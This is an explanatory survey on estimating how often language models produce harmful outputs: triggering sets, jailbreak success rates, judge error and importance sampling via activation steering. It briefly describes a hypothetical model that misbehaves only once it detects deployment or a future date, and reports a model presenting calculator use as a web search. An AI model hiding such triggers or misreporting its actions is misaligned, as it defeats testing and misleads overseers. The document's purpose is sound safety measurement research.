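# Characterizing the Full Set of Inputs That Trigger a Harmful Model Behavior

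## The set of inputs that trigger a behavior, and what can be asked about it

The triggering set of a harmful behavior is the set of all inputs that make a model produce it. If the behavior is giving working instructions for a poison, the set contains every input that makes the model give such instructions, whether or not anyone will ever type it. The triggering set is also called the behavior's preimage, the mathematical term for all the inputs that a function maps into a given set of outputs. Ordinary safety testing finds these inputs one at a time, with a tester writing a prompt, reading the answer and recording a pass or a failure. Research on the whole set draws on the statistics of rare events, on red teaming (deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a model fail) and on formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs.

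For a deterministic model, one that always gives the same output for the same input, the definition takes one line. Write M for the model, x for an input and M(x) for the output. Let C be a test that returns 1 when an output shows the target behavior and 0 when it does not. The triggering set is then

{x : C(M(x)) = 1}.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses this notation and adds an input distribution, which gives the probability of each input. In practice, C is a judge, which can be a string-matching rule, a classifier, a second model or a person. Changing the judge changes the set, even if the model stays the same.

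The definition also needs a stated space of inputs. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with numerical inputs and keeps only the part of the preimage that lies in a bounded region. In its running example, a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons takes a position in a square, two units on a side, and picks one of four parking lots, one per quadrant. The preimage of "lot 1" is the part of the square where the network picks lot 1. Ideally this is exactly one quadrant, but a trained network may get the edges wrong, and finding out where takes work even in two dimensions.

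### From prompt to output in a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, define the vocabulary as a finite set, typically of word fragments, and a text as a sequence of elements from it. From the sequence the model computes layer after layer of internal numbers, its activations. The activations at the last position yield one score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are the logits. A formula known as softmax turns logits into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

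pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the sampling temperature. A decoder picks one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Sampling draws at random, and a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

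| Decoding | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| T = 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| T = 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

Suppose the target behavior is denying the request. Under greedy decoding, this prompt is outside the triggering set. When the same model samples from the same prompt, it produces the denial about one time in fifty at temperature 1 and about one time in thirteen at temperature 2. Whether the prompt belongs to the set therefore depends on the decoding settings and on how often the denial must occur to count.

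Greedy decoding avoids the problem, and Wu and Hilton work in that setting. A "temperature 0" option usually means greedy decoding, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero. But even greedy decoding makes M a true function only under controlled conditions. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a commercial service may return slightly different probabilities for the same prompt because of how it batches requests or rounds numbers.

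For a model with sampled outputs, each prompt has its own probability of failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability: the chance that an output sampled for prompt x shows the target behavior. Write it p(x). Membership now needs a threshold τ, and the triggering set becomes

{x : p(x) > τ}.

A threshold of τ = 0 is useless because softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every possible answer, including harmful ones, has a positive probability after every prompt. A request for a pancake recipe would count as a trigger for poison instructions. Some decoders do assign zero probability to unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Changing a decoder setting can therefore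 remove a prompt from the zero-threshold set.

For real models, the choice of threshold greatly affects the size of the set. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. With one greedy answer per request, the model responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of them. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent. Sampling this many answers finds most prompts whose elicitation probability is well above one in ten thousand. A threshold of one half would give a smaller set for the same model.

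A test with few samples also blurs the boundary. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes how an attack's success rate can drop sharply as the number of successes required per prompt rises from one to ten. The attack is the same, but the stricter rule removes prompts that had passed by luck. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.3 passes a single trial 30% of the time, but passes three in a row less than 3% of the time.

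### Why nobody can list the set

Wu and Hilton's experiments use small language models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and inputs of 21 to 34 tokens, about the length of a sentence or two. For inputs of 30 tokens, there are 48,262³⁰ possibilities, or about 3×10¹⁴⁰. Even if only a 10⁻²⁰ share of these triggered the target behavior, there would be about 3×10¹²⁰ triggering inputs. A computer that had checked a billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have checked roughly 4×10²⁶.

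So the set is far too large to write down, but so sparse that finding one member by drawing inputs uniformly at random would take about 10²⁰ draws on average. Both facts hold for inputs of 30 tokens, and real prompts are often much longer.

Most of those 3×10¹⁴⁰ inputs are gibberish, so the choice of input distribution matters a great deal. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that the uniform distribution must include every catastrophic input, but that the catastrophic inputs found by sampling from it may be highly unrealistic. A distribution fitted to user traffic gives sensible weights to the prompts people write today, but may give almost no weight to a prompt that will trigger the harmful behavior next year.

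We can also know a set by describing it, without listing its members. If a model misbehaves exactly when its input starts with one particular token, its triggering set has about 7×10¹³⁵ members, and that single condition describes all of them.

### Four separate questions

Researchers ask four questions about a triggering set: whether it is empty, how much probability it has under a given input distribution, what structure it has, and which parts of the input space they can prove are free of it. These questions are easy to confuse, and small examples show why they should be kept separate.

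A good estimate of the trigger probability may not settle whether the trigger set is empty. The Alignment Research Center describes a function chosen at random from a family of functions over N inputs. Half of the family outputs 0 everywhere, the other half outputs 1 on exactly one input, and telling the two halves apart is computationally hard. A sensible estimate of the trigger probability under uniform inputs is 1/(2N), or about 2×10⁻¹⁴¹ for N = 3×10¹⁴⁰. This estimate is very good, but the chance that the set is empty is still 50%.

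A verifier can show that a violation exists without measuring how many inputs cause one. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) take a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and require that its output never fall below zero. The input (1, 0) gives −5, so the requirement fails. A standard verifier stops there and reports only that a violation exists, as it would for a network with one bad point. When they count violations on a grid with two decimal places, they find 8,951 among 10,201 points, or 87.7 percent.

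Knowing the probability may not help anyone find a trigger, either. Wu and Hilton's example is SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. A program could misbehave exactly when the SHA-256 value of its input equals one fixed string. If the function behaves as randomly as cryptographers believe, the trigger probability is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. One would then expect about 3×10⁶³ triggers among the 3×10¹⁴⁰ inputs above, but nobody knows a practical way to find one.

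Sets of triggering inputs can also differ in structure even when they have the same probability. The set of inputs that begin with one particular token has a uniform probability of 1 in 48,262. A set of the same size scattered at random over the input space has the same probability, but no description much shorter than the full list. A developer could block the first set with a one-line filter, but blocking the members already found in the scattered set would do almost nothing.

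A proof about one region can leave the rest of the input space unchecked. If five words in a sentence each have ten permitted versions, there are 100,000 possible inputs. A proof that none of them triggers the behavior would be a real guarantee, but it would cover only about 3×10⁻¹³⁶ of all 30-token inputs. Zhang and colleagues aim to characterize the preimage, the full set of triggering inputs, within a bounded region. They compute an under-approximation, which provably lies inside the preimage, and an over-approximation, which provably contains it, so any input in the region that falls outside the over-approximation is not a trigger. The computation needed for exact answers rises steeply with the size of the network. Sampling avoids much of that computation, but an estimate that the trigger probability is below one in a million does not prove that any particular region is safe.

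### Why rare triggers matter

A behavior that only one prompt in a billion triggers may still matter, depending on how many prompts the model receives, whether they resemble the prompts in the test, and who chooses them.

Volume is the simplest of these. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts traffic to OpenAI's chatbot at about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. The user base has grown since, and by July 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Angell and colleagues calculate that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one harmful output a day on average. At 2.5 billion messages, the same rate produces 2,500 a day, and even a one-in-a-billion failure occurs two or three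 times a day. A test of 1,000 prompts drawn from the same traffic would have about one chance in a million of showing that rarer failure. Jones and colleagues stress that scale alone can produce this gap between testing and deployment, even when both sets of prompts come from the same distribution.

In a 2025 talk titled *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its trigger probability is close to zero under any realistic sample of prompts from 2025, but could be close to one on the first day of 2032. The triggering set is the same on both dates, and only the distribution over inputs has changed. A low trigger probability therefore applies only to a particular distribution and may not hold when that distribution changes.

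Adversaries are the extreme case of such a shift, because they choose their inputs. An adversary who has one working prompt can use it however rare it is in ordinary traffic. Finding one doesn't always take much skill. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword harmful queries 25 times each, in the way that different users might phrase the same request. For one query, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated elicitation probability was 1.3×10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 0.28 in the worst rewording. Attackers may also put more resources into their search than the developer's red team did, according to the Alignment Research Center. It suggests treating the red team as a distribution over inputs and estimating its chance of success, even when it has never succeeded.

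### What a success rate on a prompt list leaves open

Red-teaming papers usually report an attack success rate, the fraction of attempted attacks that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish two uses of this rate. It can describe how often a given set of attacks succeeded on a given system and settings, according to a given judge, and this use is unproblematic. Most readers, however, want to infer how vulnerable the system is in general. To support that inference, the rate must estimate a defined quantity, which requires a distribution over attack goals, written criteria for success, and stated limits on the attacker's knowledge and resources. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons often lack a sound basis of this kind.

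The judge flagged Llama-3.1-8B's greedy responses to five of the 313 prompts, or 1.6 percent. If the judge was right, at least five inputs trigger the behavior under greedy decoding. The 1.6 percent doesn't estimate the share of user traffic or of the input space that triggers the behavior, because the benchmark's creators deliberately chose harmful requests. A score of zero out of 313 would have been compatible with 3×10¹²⁰ triggering inputs. Even if the 313 prompts had been a random sample of real traffic, zero failures would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only trigger probabilities above about 1 percent. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a 1 percent probability would mean 25 million failures a day.

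## Fixing the inputs, the test for harm and the number to report

Before estimating how often a model fails, a researcher has to choose an input distribution, a judge, and a number that summarizes the failures. Each choice can change the result by orders of magnitude.

### Choosing the input distribution

A trigger probability is the share of the input space that triggers the behavior, weighted by the input distribution. In the earlier example of a model that misbehaves on exactly those inputs that begin with one particular token, suppose that token is "if". With uniformly random tokens, the trigger probability is 1 in 48,262. In one of Wu and Hilton's eight input distributions, every input starts with "if", so the trigger probability would be 1. In another, the inputs contain only hexadecimal characters (digits and the letters a to f), so it would be 0. All three values are correct for the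 same model and triggering set, so a trigger probability can't be interpreted without its input distribution.

Logged user traffic is the natural choice for predicting what users will encounter. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses it. OpenAI takes conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checks the reply for misbehavior. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after a release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time. A test set of prompts that had caused failures before predicted it correctly 54 percent of the time, close to chance.

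Predicting the rates themselves is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5, but the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. That prediction was for how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test environment and the live product, which engineers can fix. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same, although they were more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially.

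Traffic samples also miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Outside researchers also lack access to the logs, which are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried a public substitute, the WildChat collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of about three on average. In six categories related to agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories.

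Failures are more common among attack prompts written by a model. Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained only to be helpful, write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. Anyone with the same model and instructions can draw more prompts from this distribution. But the result describes only this simulated attacker, which doesn't learn from failed attempts. A different attacking model or instruction would produce a different distribution, with a different trigger probability.

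Random tokens mostly produce gibberish, but the probability of every input can be calculated exactly. Importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where failures are common and then reweights the results, needs these probabilities. Nobody can calculate the probability that the next user will type a particular sentence, so the method can't be applied directly to user traffic. Random tokens also take little compute to draw. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution through each of their small models, which gave them reliable reference values for testing faster methods. They suggest having a separate generative model write more realistic inputs. The probability of each input is then the product of its token probabilities.

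A deliberately wide distribution is meant for a model that behaves well in training and badly once it detects that it is in deployment, because past traffic may not contain the cue that sets it off. Wu and Hilton propose giving some probability to every input that could occur in deployment. This makes the estimation much harder. If the wide distribution gives each input at least a millionth of its deployment probability, the trigger probability in deployment is at most a million times the one under the wide distribution. Guaranteeing a deployment rate below one in a million this way requires showing that the rate under the wide distribution is below 10⁻¹². Wu and Hilton add that the target behavior needs a definition so demanding that the model could not meet it by accident on a strange input.

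### Choosing the judge

The simplest judge checks for keywords. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early studies of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) often counted any answer that did not open with a stock refusal phrase as a success. This test takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but it counts a rambling, useless answer as harmful.

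A researcher can also fix one harmful sentence in advance and compute the probability that the model produces it. Jones and colleagues rely mostly on measures of this kind, because one pass through the network gives the probability, even when it is very small. But the model could convey the same information in many other words, so the result may be far below the probability of a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also measure the probability of a single keyword that reveals the harmful information, given the part of the sentence before it. That probability is higher, but it is relevant only if an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

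Trained classifiers and model judges read the whole answer. Mu compared six of them on two sets of human-labeled answers. HarmBench, a classifier built from the language model Llama 2 13B, agreed with the human labels on 88.3 percent of the first set. JADES, which has a model split the harmful request into sub-questions and grade the answer to each, did best with 92.3 percent. JADES's developers created the first set, but JADES also led on the second. It wrongly flagged 5.8 percent of the harmless answers in the first set and 3.9 percent in the second. JailbreakBench, which has a model give one overall verdict, was right on 85.5 percent of the second set, but more than a third of the answers it flagged were harmless.

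Judges can do much worse on the output of real attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five attack methods, counting plain requests as one, on four open-weight models. People labeled 6,642 outputs that one judge had rated harmful and found only 1,437 of them, about 22 percent, to be harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges did little better than chance. This test is harder than Mu's because it includes only outputs that a judge had already flagged, which removes the easy refusals. But a search for rare failures that keeps what a judge flags produces the same kind of sample.

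A model judge can still serve as a formal definition. Wu and Hilton give the example of defining "writes buggy code" as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. A researcher can then precisely estimate the probability that GPT-4 answers yes, but this may differ from the probability that the code contains a bug.

### Judge error when failures are rare

Suppose a model produces harmful outputs at a true rate of 10⁻⁶, and the judge flags all of them but also flags harmless outputs at a rate of 10⁻⁴. In 100 million outputs, the judge flags about 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 1 percent of the flagged outputs are harmful, and the measured rate is about 100 times too high.

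Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about computer security, where the false-alarm rate limits what a detector can do when attacks are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) states that the relative error from false positives grows as f/θ, where f is the false-positive rate and θ is the true rate of violating content. When both are 0.1 percent, about half of the flagged items are false positives.

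A false-positive rate of 10⁻⁴ is optimistic next to the 3.9 percent that Mu measured for the best judge, though Mu's second set consisted of difficult cases, and ordinary harmless answers should be easier to judge. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, with attacks making up 2 percent of cases, 11.7 percent of one detector's alerts were real when all the harmless cases were ordinary, but only 3.9 percent were real when all the harmless cases were hard. A judge's error rate thus also depends on the input distribution, so a rate measured on one distribution may not hold for another.

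Repeated sampling gives false positives more chances to occur. A judge with a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁴ has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers to one prompt. Judge error may account for some of the 74.0 percent that Angell and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B after repeated sampling. They used the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge, which also selected the outputs for *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

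The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. Let p be the measured rate, q₁ the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and q₀ the share of harmless outputs that it passes. Then

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

and solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example above, p is about 1.01×10⁻⁴, q₀ is 0.9999 and q₁ is 1, and the formula correctly returns 10⁻⁶. But it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a researcher who overestimates the false-positive rate by 1 percent would estimate a true rate of about zero. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 1 percent would take roughly 100 million human-labeled harmless outputs.

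Checking the 10,100 flagged outputs by hand takes far less work, and it finds the 100 real failures directly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a version of this method. It multiplies each attack's success rate by the share of flagged outputs that people confirm as harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after this correction.

Reviewing the cases a judge flags cannot recover the failures it misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and in one set of results it flagged nothing. No formula can correct a measured rate of zero from such a judge, so estimating the true rate requires independent human labels.

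### Choosing the number

There are several ways to combine the elicitation probabilities p(x) of individual prompts into one number. Jones and colleagues define three, which they use to forecast failures in deployment. For n queries x₁, …, xₙ drawn from the input distribution:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries, max p(xᵢ).
- Behavior frequency is the share of queries in the distribution whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, or Pr[p(x) > τ].
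- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once, 1 − ∏(1 − p(xᵢ)).

Consider a population in which 99.9 percent of prompts fail with probability 10⁻⁶ and the other 0.1 percent fail with probability 0.01. The behavior frequency above a threshold of 0.005 is 0.1 percent, however many queries the model receives. The other two measures depend on n:

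| Queries | Chance that worst-query risk is 0.01 | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | over 99.9% |

Of 100,000 queries, about 100 come from the risky group, and these contribute one expected failure. The other 99,900 contribute 0.1. The expected total is therefore 1.1 failures, which gives a 67 percent chance of at least one.

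Aggregate risk suits a developer who worries about accidents in ordinary use, but it doesn't show how the risk is distributed across prompts. If every prompt failed with the same probability of 1.1×10⁻⁵, the aggregate risk for 100,000 queries would still be 67 percent, but the behavior frequency above 0.005 would be zero and there would be no small group of prompts to fix. In the mixed population, by contrast, blocking one prompt in a thousand would prevent about nine in ten failures.

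Worst-query risk matters more against an attacker, who can find a bad prompt and repeat it. Three hundred attempts with a prompt from the risky group have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 0.03 percent for an ordinary prompt. Behavior frequency measures the share of prompts that routinely trigger the behavior, but the result depends on the threshold τ. Raising τ from 0.005 to 0.02 reduces this population's behavior frequency to zero.

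### Why published success rates are hard to compare

Papers on jailbreaks often compare attack success rates that were measured in different ways. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a case where one attack scored 0.89 and another 0.31 against Llama 2 13B Chat. For the first attack, the researchers drew 392 answers per prompt under 49 decoder settings, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted the prompt as a success if that answer was harmful. For the second, they drew a single answer. If a prompt has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer on each try, it has a 98 percent chance of producing at least one in 392 tries. In the mixed population above, moving from one try to the best of 392 would raise the success rate about 125-fold with no change to the model or the prompts.

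To test how much repetition alone achieves, Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak. The success rate was 0.83 when they took the best of 50 answers to each request at a temperature of 2.0. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, with about 50 tries each, and the best method scored 0.88. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the 0.05 gap is approximate. Most of the 17 methods did worse than repetition, scoring below 0.6.

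The number of tries can also change which model looks safer. In Angell and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B tied under greedy decoding. After 10,000 samples per prompt, Qwen had given harmful answers to 63.9 percent of prompts and Llama to 74.0 percent.

The prompts themselves may not test for harm. The 160 requests in the jailbreak study were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two plainly allowed requests. The success rate on such a list may be high because the model answers reasonable questions.

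Judge error can also make two equally safe models appear to differ. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true attack success rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each. On one model, the judge catches 90 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30 percent of harmless ones, which gives a reported rate of 0.6. On the other, it catches 76 percent and wrongly flags 16 percent, which gives a reported rate of 0.46. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack method.

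Red teaming can still show that a failure exists, since one confirmed harmful answer is enough. Comparing rates takes more than that, and researchers often cannot repair a bad comparison afterwards because they would need detailed records of the individual attempts.

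## Measuring how often one prompt produces the harmful output

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a sampled answer to it is harmful. The simplest way to estimate it is to sample n answers, use the judge to count the k harmful ones, and compute k/n. When harmful answers are rare, this estimate has a typical relative error of about 1/√k, so a typical error of 10 percent requires about 100 harmful answers. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, that takes about a million samples.

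The 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval is the range of probabilities consistent with an observed count of k harmful answers. At the lower limit, k or more harmful answers would occur in only 2.5 percent of experiments, and at the upper limit, k or fewer would occur in only 2.5 percent. Both limits come from the exact binomial formula, so the interval contains the true value at least 95 percent of the time, even when k is tiny. However, the interval can be very wide. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a range from 4.8×10⁻⁴ to 1.8×10⁻³. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives a range from 2.5×10⁻⁶ to 5.6×10⁻⁴, with an upper limit more than 200 times the lower.

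With no harmful answers at all, only an upper limit remains. If a prompt fails with probability p, the chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the one-sided 95 percent limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 10,000 samples the limit is about 3×10⁻⁴. A prompt right at that limit would still fail 300,000 times in a billion queries.

### What 10,000 samples per request find

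Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 1.6 to 74.0 percent is one of five results from Angell and colleagues, who gave the same 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five open-weight models. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
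| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B fails on only one request under greedy decoding and on 56 under repeated sampling, though some of the 56 may be judge errors.

Olmo never gave a flagged answer to the other 257 requests. The zero-failure limit for each is 3×10⁻⁴, so the experiment can't distinguish a request that fails once in 100,000 tries from one that fails once in a trillion. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many samples, and the experiment already needed 3.13 million answers per model.

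### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling gets around this by drawing answers from a different model, one that misbehaves often, and then correcting for the switch. Fix the prompt. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and let C(y) be 1 if the judge calls y harmful and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is the total probability of the harmful answers:

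p = Σ P(y) C(y).

Now take a second model, the proposal, which gives answer y with probability Q(y). Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) changes nothing:

p = Σ Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)] · C(y).

But the right-hand side is now an average over answers drawn from the proposal, where each harmful answer counts with weight w(y) = P(y)/Q(y). Drawing n answers from the proposal therefore gives the estimate

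p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) C(yᵢ).

This estimate equals p on average, as long as the proposal gives nonzero probability to every harmful answer the original model can produce.

Suppose 500 draws from the proposal include 250 harmful answers, whose weights average 2×10⁻⁴. Those weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴. Plain sampling with 500 draws would have had only a 5 percent chance of producing a harmful answer.

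This estimate is more reliable when the weights are more even. If all 250 weights are equal, the relative error is about 4.5 percent. But the same average could come from 249 answers with weights of 4×10⁻⁵ and one with a weight of 0.04. That one answer would make up 80 percent of the estimate, and a rerun that missed it would give 2×10⁻⁵. Uneven weights are a real risk with text because an answer's weight is a product of ratios, one for each token. If the proposal makes every token of a 100-token answer only 9 percent more likely, the answer's weight falls to about 2×10⁻⁴.

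The ideal proposal produces only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model, so Q(y) = P(y)C(y)/p. Every weight then equals p, so one draw gives the exact result. Building it requires already knowing p, so the practical aim is to get close.

Training a proposal for this purpose is difficult because an event with probability μ appears only about once in 1/μ ordinary samples, which leaves few examples to train on (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). Angell and colleagues avoid this problem by modifying the original model. They compare its activations on harmful and harmless requests, and use the difference to make it refuse less often. This is a form of activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it generates text. The method requires neither training nor harmful answers from the original model.

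Steering harder produces more harmful answers, but it also moves the proposal further from the original model and makes the weights more uneven. To limit this, Angell and colleagues either blend the two models' next-token probabilities or use the steered model to generate the first few tokens and the original model to generate the rest. After the switch, the proposal and the original model assign each token the same probability, so the remaining tokens contribute a factor of 1 to the weight.

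The remaining settings are the steering strength, the blend and the switching point. Angell and colleagues generate answers under randomly chosen settings, weight the harmful ones by how likely the original model was to write them, and keep the settings that make those weighted answers most probable. This approximately finds the settings that bring the proposal closest to the perfect one. They tune on a tenth of the requests and use the same proposal for every request.

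Importance sampling with 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with plain sampling with 10,000. Angell and colleagues report a 10- to 20-fold reduction in samples, and say that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. They also tested the method on flattery and made-up facts, using 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behavior.

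### How a precise estimate can be wrong

The estimate of 10⁻⁴ from the earlier 500 draws could be too low if the proposal misses one kind of harmful answer. Suppose all 250 harmful answers in those draws comply openly, but the original model also sometimes starts with a refusal and then gives the information anyway. If this happens with probability 9×10⁻⁴, the true total is 10⁻³. A proposal built to refuse less might rarely write such an answer. If it never does, every run will give about 10⁻⁴, a tenth of the true value, and drawing more samples will narrow the error bars without correcting the estimate.

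Mixing the original model into the proposal ensures that it can eventually produce the missing kind of answer, but this may not help in a run of ordinary size. Suppose the proposal produces such answers with probability 9×10⁻⁵, so that each has a weight of 10. About 96 percent of runs with 500 draws will contain none and give an estimate of 10⁻⁴. Most of the others will contain one, which raises the estimate to about 2 percent. Almost every run is therefore far from the true probability, even though the average over all runs is correct.

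A batch of plain samples is a useful safeguard. In this example, 10,000 plain samples would contain about ten harmful answers, enough to expose the error. But the same number of samples would probably contain no failures whose probability is far below 10⁻⁴, which are the failures that most require importance sampling.

The published checks have the same limitation. Angell and colleagues' comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 plain samples. For Olmo-3-7B, that would remove about four requests in five. Even for a request with a harmful-answer rate of 10⁻⁴, the plain-sampling reference would rest on about one harmful answer and so have a 200-fold uncertainty. The method has therefore passed a fair test for failures more common than about one in a thousand, but only a weak test for those near one in ten thousand.

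Some of the reported estimates are far lower. For one request about demeaning someone, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5.0×10⁻¹², or an average of one failure in 200 billion plainly sampled answers. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request is exactly zero, even though softmax gives every possible answer a positive probability, probably because the proposal happened to produce no answer that the judge labeled harmful. Rewording requests produced estimates many orders of magnitude higher, and plain sampling confirmed the highest of them. The lowest reported estimates are too small to confirm this way and are best read as meaning that harmful answers were too rare for this proposal to find easily.

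Steering also requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers can't apply the method to a closed commercial model. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions, with models that answer without a long chain of reasoning first. They give formulas for reasoning models and conversations, but a product of ratios over thousands of reasoning tokens could vary enormously from one answer to the next.

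### Sampling without a proposal model

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method from statistical physics that needs only the original model's own completions. They start with a score φ(y) that measures how extreme a completion is, and aim to sample from a tilted version of the model's distribution:

P_λ(y) ∝ P(y) · exp(−λφ(y)).

A negative λ favors high scores and a positive λ favors low ones. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so the researchers build a Markov chain, a sequence of completions in which each is a modification of the last. At each step they cut the current completion at a random point and have the model write a new ending. If the new completion scores further in the favored direction, they keep it. Otherwise they keep it with probability exp(−λ(φ_new − φ_old)). With λ = −2, for example, they keep a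 new completion that scores one point lower about 14 percent of the time. The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule, so the method doesn't need them.

Dorman and colleagues run chains with increasingly strong tilts, combine the samples, and reweight them to recover the original distribution. They tested this on TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, using 100-token continuations of one fixed opening. They measured the readability and log-probability of the continuations rather than harm. The readability index was based on the length of words and sentences, and a "failure" was a story too difficult for a child.

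Both the chains and plain sampling used about 400 million tokens per score. Plain sampling produced 4.2 million completions, but almost none were in the tails, while the chains reached densities orders of magnitude lower. The chains also found examples of the rare behavior. The hardest-to-read stories were often a single syllable repeated dozens of times, and the model gave these texts a high probability.

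However, neighboring completions in a chain resemble one another, so a million of them carry less information than a million independent samples. A chain may also be too short. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their chains, some of the tail estimates changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, which is often good enough for a probability that nobody could otherwise measure.

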